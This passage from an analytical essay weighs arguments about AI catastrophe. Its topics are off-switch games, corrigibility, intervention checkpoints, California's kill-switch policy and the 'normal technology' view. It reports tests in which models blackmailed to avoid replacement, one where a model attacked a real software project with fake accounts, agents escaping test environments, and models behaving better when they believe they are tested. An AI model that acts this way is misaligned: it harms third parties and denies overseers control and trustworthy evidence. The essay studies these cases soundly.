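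Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained system has a goal stored somewhere inside it, separate from its habits. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given more and more plans to choose from, it would probably pick something silly, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, and would not start blackmailing the management. The silly plan would not help the patient, but it would not threaten human control of the world either.

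Belrose and Pope are right that counting possible goals can't give a probability of disaster, which removes one reason for fear. But good results like those of the face generators don't show that a system will be safe in unfamiliar situations, because they come from cases that resemble the training examples. Belrose and Pope say it is an open question which of a system's habits will prevail in those situations.

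Premise 4 also has a version that doesn't rely on counting. Developers now train agents by trial and error on many kinds of long tasks, and reinforce whatever leads to success. Gaining access to more files, computing power or time helps with many of these tasks. If the scoring doesn't penalize agents for taking what they were not given, training may reinforce this behavior, just as it reinforces checking their work. The strength of this effect depends on what developers reward and how well they can spot cheating, so the mathematics of random goals doesn't help estimate it.

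Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also doubts that useful machines will have to be "goal-directed" in the dangerous sense, because she thinks people use the word for different things. The dangerous kind of machine judges every option by a single standard and takes every opportunity to do better by it. Useful machines may need much less than that. In her example, an improved thermostat might also open and close the windows, while a machine at the far end of the scale would buy up research laboratories and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees.

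She grants that companies have reasons to want more goal-directed machines, since a machine that can work out its own plans saves people from having to do it. But if single-minded machines tend to do damage, most buyers will prefer one that tidies the house competently without looking for strange new ways to keep it tidy. She expects the market to settle on machines that are less than fully goal-directed, though perhaps more so than would be good for everyone else, because some of the damage falls on people who didn't buy the machine.

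The agents of 2026 partly fit Grace's picture. They keep working toward a goal for days, which her simplest machines could not do, but they also follow many other instructions and habits. Her argument is weakest where buyers care more about winning than about side effects. An army or a trading firm may pay extra for a system that looks for strange new ways to succeed.

### What current models do

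In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic reported tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model worked for a fictional firm that planned to replace it or changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential documents. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail 96 percent of the time. Models did these things less often when instructed not to, but did not stop entirely. Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests.

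This appears to be what premise 4 predicts, since the models acted against people who stood between them and a goal or threatened to replace them. Skeptics answer that the tests resemble fiction. The researchers deliberately left the models few other options and supplied an embarrassing secret of the kind that becomes important later in a thriller, so a model trained to continue text may simply have continued the story. Claude Opus 4's remarks give this some support. It chose blackmail in about 55 percent of the cases in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested. The gap could also count against the skeptics, since the model behaved worse when it apparently believed the consequences were real.

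*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a careful skeptical paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The institute is a government body that itself tests for these dangers. Several of the ape research teams believed that their chimpanzees had learned to use signs much as people use words. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming: striking anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory, and a readiness to say that a model "wants" or "schemes" when a plainer description would do. They don't claim that the danger is imaginary, but they want experiments that could distinguish a stable goal from a reaction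 to the wording of a prompt.

These are good criticisms of what researchers infer about a model's mind. A chimpanzee that only imitates signing, for example, has not learned a language. But the criticisms matter less to the people a model's actions affect, because a system that only imitates a blackmailer can still send the threat if it has access to real email. It needs no inner life to do this, just as Russell's coffee robot needs none to resist being switched off.

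An incident in July 2026 weakened the complaint about fictional settings. During a cybersecurity test at the same institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. Its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), reports that when staff replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when staff asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

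That last result weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, because the model, like OpenAI's agents, did not act on its moral knowledge. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Skeptics can still object that the incident is a poor guide to what customers will see, because the institute had switched on internet access and switched off the model's usual safeguards against hacking. The model also may not have believed that the target was real. And attacking a stranger's software looks more like treating other people as obstacles to a task than like trying to survive or gain lasting power. That behavior is the part of premise 4 that Russell cares about most, but it gives little support to the idea that a machine would have long-term ambitions.

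Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Better training may be the reason, and if so, LeCun was right that developers notice bad behavior and correct it. But the newer models also wrote more often that they were being tested, and Claude Opus 4 had behaved far better when it wrote this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model treats the situation as real.

Neither reading settles what a far stronger system would do. If today's models are acting out a role, a stronger model might drop the role, or it might continue and be capable enough to succeed. If they really do pursue their tasks in ways that harm other people, better training might correct this before they become dangerous. No current model could have kept control of anything for long, so no test has yet shown how a model behaves when seizing power would work. As models get better at recognizing tests,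 their good behavior in tests will be weaker evidence of how they would behave in that situation.

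## Whether people could switch it off or correct it

Premise 5 is that people could not reliably switch off such a machine or correct it in some less drastic way. But a machine with good reason to resist might still be easy to stop. According to Russell, perhaps the most common response to the danger among AI researchers is that "we can always just switch it off".

### What a switch needs

The objection that people could just switch an AI off assumes that a switch exists, that people would know when to use it, and that the machine would let them. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. Leaded gasoline is an example of the second one failing. Refineries could have stopped adding lead in any year after the 1920s, but governments took about half a century to decide that they should.

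An off switch for software has to stop every running copy. A company can do this if the model runs only on computers it controls, but nobody can once outsiders have downloaded the model's files.

Michio Kaku's chip, which would shut a robot off if it had murderous thoughts, is meant to settle all three claims at once. But it would miss a paperclip machine that thinks only about raw materials, and it might stop a surgical robot for thinking about cutting people open, or a robot that writes crime novels for thinking about poison. A chip that could predict the results of each plan would itself be a very capable machine, so its makers would need a way to switch it off too.

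Even rare false alarms would be a problem. If a robot forms a million plans a day and the chip wrongly flags one in 10,000, the robot will shut down 100 times a day. Its owner would soon make the chip less sensitive or take it out.

A person deciding whether to switch a machine off depends partly on that machine for information. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a strict standard that Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt call shutdown instructability. Among other things, the machine must ensure that people order it to stop whenever leaving it on would do more harm than good on average. Obedience alone is a much weaker standard, because a machine that would obey any order to stop could still slant its reports so that nobody gave one.

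The oldest of these worries is whether the machine would let people switch it off. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing considered keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", and thought that even then people should feel greatly humbled. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of being switched off and taken steps to prevent it. He says people can no more switch it off than they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares.

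The comparison with AlphaGo assumes too much. Hardly anyone could beat AlphaGo at Go, but its engineers could have switched it off in the middle of any game, because all it could do was place stones. A prisoner can likewise foresee that the guard will lock the door and be unable to prevent it. Russell's reply works only for a machine that can act on what it foresees, for instance by copying itself to computers that nobody is watching. The reply therefore depends partly on premise 6, the claim that the machine would have the means to overpower humanity. It does show that people couldn't count on taking the machine by surprise.

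### The off-switch game

Russell would rather build a machine that has no reason to defend its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell worked out when this is possible.

In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for her, but it doesn't know what *U* is, and she does. It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or defer by telling her its plan and waiting. If it defers, she allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative.

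Suppose the robot thinks that *U* is 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

| The robot's choice | If *U* = 10 | If *U* = −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to her | 10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

Deferring beats acting by 6 points, the average harm she prevents (0.3 × 20). The robot leaves its switch alone because she will press it only when that serves the robot's own aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person always gives the robot some advantage, as long as the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

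The robot treats her decision differently from other interruptions because her decision is evidence of whether the action is good. If lightning, which provides no such evidence, had an even chance of disabling the robot before it could act, waiting through the storm would be worth only half a point instead of 1, so the robot would act at once or take shelter.

Deferring loses its advantage when the robot is certain of *U*. If it knows that *U* is 10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, and any chance that she will press the switch by mistake makes acting better.

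Mistakes also reduce the advantage for a robot that is unsure. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. In the example, deferring is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

which is more than 1 as long as she errs less than about 46 percent of the time. A robot that is 99 percent sure the action is worth 10 is much harder to please. Acting is worth 9.7 to it and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it will defer only if she errs less than about 2 percent of the time. (The paper uses a gentler kind of error, in which she goes wrong mostly when little is at stake, but the pattern is the same.)

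Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. Worryingly, a superintelligence might have similar grounds for treating adults like toddlers. As it learned more about what people want, it would become more certain of its own judgment and have less reason to defer, just as it became more powerful.

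Designers could make the robot less sure than the evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Another limitation stated in the paper is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If it had another source, the robot might do best to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

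### What the person doesn't know

The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, drops this assumption.

In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows which version its code was written for, but she doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth these amounts to both of them:

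| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to go by averages. With the old version, saying yes is worth −1 point on average, so she refuses. With the new version, it is worth 2, so she agrees. Each version is equally likely, so always asking is worth 1 point on average. They do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, a policy worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 points. The best possible assistant therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

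This harms nobody, since she would choose the same policy herself. But an onlooker who saw a machine bypass its switch could not tell whether it was acting for or against her interests. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which the obvious remedies, giving the person more information or the machine less, make the machine defer less often. The problem disappears if the machine can tell her everything it has observed, but it can't do that if it takes in more data in a minute than she could read in a lifetime.

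### Carey's objection

Researchers call a machine corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", in a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the off-switch game delivers corrigibility only if the programmers made no serious mistakes elsewhere. (CIRL is the technical framework behind Russell's assistance games.)

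His example is a plan whose true value is 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The plan gains 2 points or loses 50. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A machine with this error still treats θ as uncertain, as it should under the theory, but it calculates that the plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than the 0 it gets for shutting down, so it ignores the order to stop. The error and the harmful value of θ coincide in 5 percent of cases, which makes the average loss across all cases 2.5 points. The most anyone can gain in this game is 2 points, so no set of orders makes the machine worth having.

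People want a shutdown button that works when everything else has gone wrong. The off-switch game guarantees one only if the machine's model of what people might want is correct, and that model is one of the things most likely to be wrong in such a case.

Carey then tries three obvious fixes. If the programmers hard-code the machine to stop on command, the person can order a safer plan worth 1 point and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This strategy is worth 0.9 points on average. But a faulty machine that can take the hard-coding into account may avoid any situation in which the button works. Rewarding the machine heavily for shutting down makes machines without faults shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on makes it nearly indifferent, so a trivial benefit, such as a use for the button's parts, can decide whether it shuts down.

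He would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously and that works even if the rest of the program is full of errors. The machine would also need to have no reason to remove the module. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not present one.

Another approach, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls ignorance, is to build a machine that plans as if nobody will ever switch it off, so it has no reason to guard against that. Some ordinary trial-and-error learning methods already behave roughly like this, so pursuing a goal doesn't necessarily lead a machine to resist being switched off. It is less clear how a machine that understands the world well enough to run a company could remain unaware that people can switch it off.

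None of this mathematics applies directly to the language models of 2026, because their developers train them on examples and ratings rather than giving them an explicit formula for what a person might want. The closest thing to Carey's sign error would be a training process that rewarded the wrong behavior. His objection would still apply, since a model with badly trained goals may also have been badly trained in how it responds to correction. The game refutes the idea that a capable machine must resist being switched off, but it falls well short of showing that people could rely on one not to resist.

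### Learning from accidents

Yann LeCun expects AI to become safe as cars and aircraft did, through years of use and improvement, and doesn't think safety requires a proof in advance. In 2023 he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930, before anyone had built a jet engine, how to make one safe. Early jet engines lasted only tens of hours between overhauls, and engineers made them extremely reliable by studying what broke.

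This is a good description of how most technologies became safe, and it fits part of the record in AI. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents did limited damage and led to calls for new safeguards within months. LeCun could add that many machines would probably hide their intentions badly before one could hide them perfectly, so people would catch some of the earlier ones first.

The method depends on accidents that people survive and can learn from. When two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight in early 1954, airlines grounded the rest while investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue in the cabins. A machine planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would avoid the small accidents that would serve as warnings. Even with a clumsier machine, engineers who retrain it until it stops showing signs of deception might remove only the signs.

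Steven Pinker trusts society more than engineers, arguing in a passage Russell quotes that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with the serious risks from AI. Russell answers that this culture has produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming. He adds that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, so Pinker can't use it as a reason for those people to stop.

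Fukushima is a stronger example for Russell than Chernobyl, which Pinker could fairly dismiss as the product of a secretive state. Nuclear power also shows that societies do react to danger, though in this case only after an accident. From 1991 to 2010 the world added only about a tenth as much new nuclear capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. Russell's point about what makes up a safety culture is harder to answer. Airlines are safe because thousands of people are paid to worry about crashes, and Pinker's argument gives no reason to do without such people in AI.

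### Checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a broader version of this optimism, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. People who make this argument accept that a superintelligence may arrive and that its goals may conflict with human values.

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, creating a fully automated economy, granting it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
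3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way.

Pinker says the answer to an imaginary "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent and tamperproof is simple: "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, so it would have reason to preserve people, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and said they would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, though mainly because of malicious use.

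Swoboda and colleagues don't find the checkpoints that come after superintelligence arrives convincing. A machine that is far better than people at planning and persuasion could get resources by manipulating markets or officials, and could hack into facilities. It could keep copies of itself in many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage.

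They consider the decision whether to build such a system "more promising", but point out that people would have to recognize the danger before the system exists and agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised developers. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined.

The best rejoinder is that their criticism of the later checkpoints assumes a finished superintelligence. By definition, such a machine is better than people at nearly everything that matters in a contest with them, so we should expect it to get past the checkpoints. If David Thorstad or Robin Hanson is right about the pace of improvement, people will meet many weaker machines first. A system that is brilliant at programming but bad at persuasion could still fail at one of these checkpoints, and people would learn from catching it. The argument therefore depends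 heavily on premise 2, the claim that the step to superintelligence could be quick.

Having several checkpoints also helps, though less than it seems to, because the same cause could defeat several at once. If each of the five independently had an even chance of stopping the danger, the danger would get past all of them only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). But if there is a 20 percent chance that competition between companies or countries leads people to let the machine through every checkpoint, the danger gets through at least 20 percent of the time, however many checkpoints there are.

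Even with this repair, the conclusion is only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe. Many gamblers lose everything even though they can leave the table after any hand. Premise 5 is about what people could do reliably, so the skeptic also needs a reason to expect them to make the right decision when a catastrophe threatens.

The evidence on that has changed since the failed pause of 2023. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea. President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax and urged American companies to stay ahead of China. AI developers had come closer to recognizing a point at which they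 should act, but they still hadn't agreed on what to do when they reached it.

### California's kill switch

On September 18, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order telling state agencies to study whether the state could require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier, and attributes his change of mind to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other companies.

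The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes Newsom admitting that "kill switch" is a term that "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to". Jason Goldman, one of his four expert advisers, said that whether anyone can reliably shut a model down is among the hardest questions in AI safety governance, in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

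The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November and addresses all three claims contained in "just switch it off". One is that a switch exists. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the report describes a set of procedures, not a single button. Companies would work with cloud providers to halt training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access to a model. Another claim is that the machine wouldn't prevent people from using the switch. Independent testers would regularly check that a model can't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

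The report proposes independent testing throughout development and faster reporting to help people know when to act. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the current 15 days. It also quotes a METR employee who told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they check. The panel suggests the state might assign auditors itself.

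Under a California proposal, a company would first have to contain a dangerous model itself, and the state could step in if it failed. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control. Their order would take effect at once, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. That standard protects companies from overcautious officials, but officials would find it hard to meet if a machine behaved well until it was ready to act.

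The proposal may matter more before a superintelligence exists. The governor's announcement, carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), includes a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors. Swoboda and colleagues consider this kind of early checkpoint more promising, and officials could use it without having to outwit a machine smarter than they are.

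All of this still needs legislation. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that in late November Newsom said his administration had drafted it and asked lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office. They return to Sacramento on December 7. Even if they pass it, California could not stop a developer in another country, and according to the report, it would be hard to disable models already running on independent servers elsewhere.

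## Whether an AI could overpower humanity

Premise 6 is the further claim that a superintelligence would have the means to overpower humanity. A model doesn't necessarily have those means just because nobody can stop it. California, for example, may be unable to stop a model that runs on servers abroad, but that doesn't show the model could overpower humanity. Skeptics can therefore reject premise 6 even if they accept that a superintelligence would be brilliant, have terrible goals and prevent anyone from switching it off.

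### From a clever plan to an empty planet

The premise conflates intelligence, power and the ability to cause extinction. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is skill at finding plans that work, while power is the ability to carry them out when other people object. A prisoner can devise a perfect escape plan but be unable to carry it out without a key. Causing extinction takes more than power over people. The presidents of the United States and Russia command most of the world's nuclear weapons, but neither could count on killing everyone even by firing every weapon they command.

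*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces the steps between a dangerous AI system and human extinction. People live far apart and in very different conditions, so even the worst disaster in history could leave survivors who adapt. To cause extinction, the system would have to do physical harm, the harm would have to spread, efforts to stop it would have to fail, civilization would have to break down, and the survivors would have to be unable to preserve or rebuild anything. Evidence for one of these steps isn't evidence for the rest. A model's top marks in a virology exam, for example, are at most some evidence for the first step.

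### Thinking and doing

Kevin Kelly, who also denies that intelligence forms a single scale, uses the term "thinkism" in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* for the belief that a great enough mind could solve hard problems just by thinking about them. He argues, for example, that no intelligence could work out how the human body ages by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Someone has to run experiments, and cells divide at their own pace however clever the experimenter is. Simulations can run faster than the processes they model only because they leave something out, so people still have to check them against the real thing.

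Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* (2024) makes the same point using the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials before he found a good filament for his light bulb. AI's recent successes in mathematics are consistent with this, since proving a theorem doesn't require a laboratory.

Kelly's argument works well against scenarios in which a machine invents a new kind of weapon in a weekend just by thinking. But a machine might not need new science to gain power. It could break into computers, forge documents and bribe officials using existing methods, and a hacker learns within seconds whether an attack has worked. If it did need experiments, it could get people to run them, as the head of a laboratory does. Those experiments would take time, so Kelly's argument is a good reason to expect a slower rise to power, but a weaker reason to expect no rise at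 all.

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski uses animals to argue that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control. He asks how Stephen Hawking could have put an unwilling cat in a carrier. Hawking was almost completely paralyzed, so even a perfect understanding of the cat's behavior would not have helped him. Einstein, who could use his arms, might not have done much better. Cegłowski also cites the Emu War of 1932, in which Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus that were damaging crops, but gave up after the birds scattered.

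But Hawking could have asked a nurse to catch the cat, and the emus survived because Australia didn't care very much about winning. In the 19th century, settlers wiped out the emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island, largely by hunting them. Cegłowski shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee success in a particular struggle, but the less intelligent side can still lose everything over a longer period.

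A better reason for doubt is Grace's argument that humans are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. Within a society, intelligence doesn't bring enormous power either. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the high-IQ club, is not a major force in the world. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about Donald Trump, whose power comes from an office that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

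Some skeptics argue that a machine somewhat smarter than a person should not be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. A machine would also start without property, votes or legal rights, any wages it earned would go to its owners, and people would have good reason to distrust it.

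This is a strong objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman machine could take over the world, but it is much weaker against many machines, because they could form a society of their own. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another, which would put them in an even stronger position than in the usual argument. She thinks a lot depends on how much thinking they do in total. Machines that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, while machines as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. Since copying a model costs little once the hardware exists, the number of computers may matter more than how clever each copy is.

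She also applies the argument for AI risk to corporations. They pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and don't share all of humanity's values, yet people have so far kept them more or less under control. One can answer that corporations consist of people, who may refuse an order or call a journalist. She replies that the argument for AI risk should then include this difference explicitly. That seems right, and it also suggests a danger in companies replacing their staff with AI agents, since they would lose the people who might refuse or speak out.

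### Caplan and the un-nice governments

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, accepts more of the case than most skeptics do. In March 2016, Caplan answered a list of claims from Eliezer Yudkowsky one by one. He agreed that AI systems would not automatically be nice, and that a machine with no hatred of people might still use their atoms for paperclips. But he sided with Hanson against a sudden leap in ability, and said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son was old enough to drive in ten years' time. (Driverless taxis did make that deadline, at least in some American cities.)

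Caplan thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, because no species or group is automatically nice. Yudkowsky needed the stronger claim that AI systems have a substantial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found this plausible, but only because governments would build such systems on purpose. He was no more afraid of these systems than of the un-nice governments that already exist. He thought a bigger role for machines might even make the world a little safer, because human error and passion have played such a large part in nuclear politics.

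Yudkowsky replied by asking which part of the danger Caplan rejected. He asked whether Caplan thought that a paperclip machine smarter than people would be harmless, that machines would never get much smarter than people, or that nobody would build such a machine by accident. Another reader pointed out that Caplan had already accepted that dangerous goals could arise without a malevolent government.

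The comparison with governments is reassuring only if the machines are about as powerful as governments. Dictators have rivals abroad, depend on soldiers who might disobey, and eventually die. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Caplan himself argued that totalitarian regimes tend to soften when a leader dies and less committed successors take over, and he worried that life-extending technology could remove this weakness. A machine in charge would not need such technology, so his argument is a reason to fear un-nice machines more than un-nice governments.

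### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most developed alternative to Bostrom and Russell's view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so doesn't require drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

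Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will go on becoming more capable indefinitely, but they are concerned with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Bostrom and Russell assume that capable systems will become powerful and look for ways to make them safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent capable systems from gaining that much power. They point out that modern people have nearly the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools. In their view, AI is another such tool, so AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI. They don't think AI alone would have a meaningful advantage, except in a few tasks such as chess, where speed of calculation decides the result.

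Slow adoption is supposed to give people time to keep this advantage. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations have to adapt to it. After Edison opened his first power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factories had to change their layout to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it.

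Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned to beat every human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. A sepsis-detection tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals missed two thirds of cases, and it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

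Narayanan and Kapoor think this process would weed out a paperclip maximizer long before it ran anything important. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They also trust in safeguards such as giving an AI access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and building circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it exceeds a safe limit. They regard deception as an engineering problem that better AI can help solve.

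The robot in the shop is a poor test of a machine that hides its intentions, because such a machine would pay for the paperclips to avoid suspicion. Safety would then depend on the monitoring and restrictions. These might work, but nobody has shown that they would work against something much better than people at finding gaps in them. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is a problem for this approach because it happened in a test, before the slow process of adoption had begun.

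Slow average adoption can also hide very fast adoption in a few places. Only 16 percent of American employees used AI daily in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. Yet OpenAI's researchers had greatly increased their use of agents. An AI seeking power would benefit more from access to an AI company than from widespread use in ordinary workplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave out military AI, where a government might quickly give AI control of weapons for fear that a rival would do so first.

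They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are testable. They argue that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance and that good teams are already close to the limit of accuracy. Scott Alexander replied that evolution on the savanna had no reason to produce the best possible forecasters. Their own summary of the exchange shows that this partly misses their point, since they credit people's forecasts to data, training and tools as well as to brains.

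By late 2026 the forecasting prediction had narrowly survived. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the ten best bots statistically tied with a team of ten professionals. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in spring 2025. If the bots stay level with the professionals for several years, that would suggest Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit on AI forecasting, but if they pull ahead, the claim that AI alone has no great advantage will lose one of its main supports.

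The comparison between AI alone and people with AI is also weak because it assumes that the AI on the human side is loyal. If people depend on a few models from a few companies, and those models share a fault, many of their AI systems could fail or turn against them at the same time. Understanding AI predicts that people will have their own AI systems to defend themselves if others go rogue. This would help a good deal, as long as people could tell which systems to trust.

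### Resilience, and second thoughts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some attacks and accidents to happen despite precautions, so their main remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a swindler. They would therefore rather improve spam filters, browsers and staff training than try to build a model that nobody can misuse. They argue that the same measures would protect people from a misaligned AI.

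Narayanan and Kapoor want to spread powerful AI widely so that no company or government controls it all, which puts them in conflict with people who want to keep the most capable models in few hands. They admit that their policy could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if they are wrong. They don't think a compromise between the two policies would work.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects, among other claims, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 with a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They repeated that many limits on a machine's power lie outside the machine, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. But they added in a note that they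 are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, and said that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale. This is a larger concession than the rest of the guide suggests, because it makes their argument depend partly on premise 2.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology at all. He accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labor market but thought the risks might justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan clarified that slow adoption gives no protection from misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to change. The danger then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

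They expect defenders to do well in the long run, as happened with earlier programs that search software for flaws. Those programs were far better than any unaided person, and anyone could download them, but defenders used them to greater effect. They don't expect a smooth transition this time, and name schools, hospitals and power grids as badly defended. Restricting access to the best models would help for only a few months, they estimate, before freely available ones caught up. They concede that governments have done little to build resilience, because it requires many agencies to work together.

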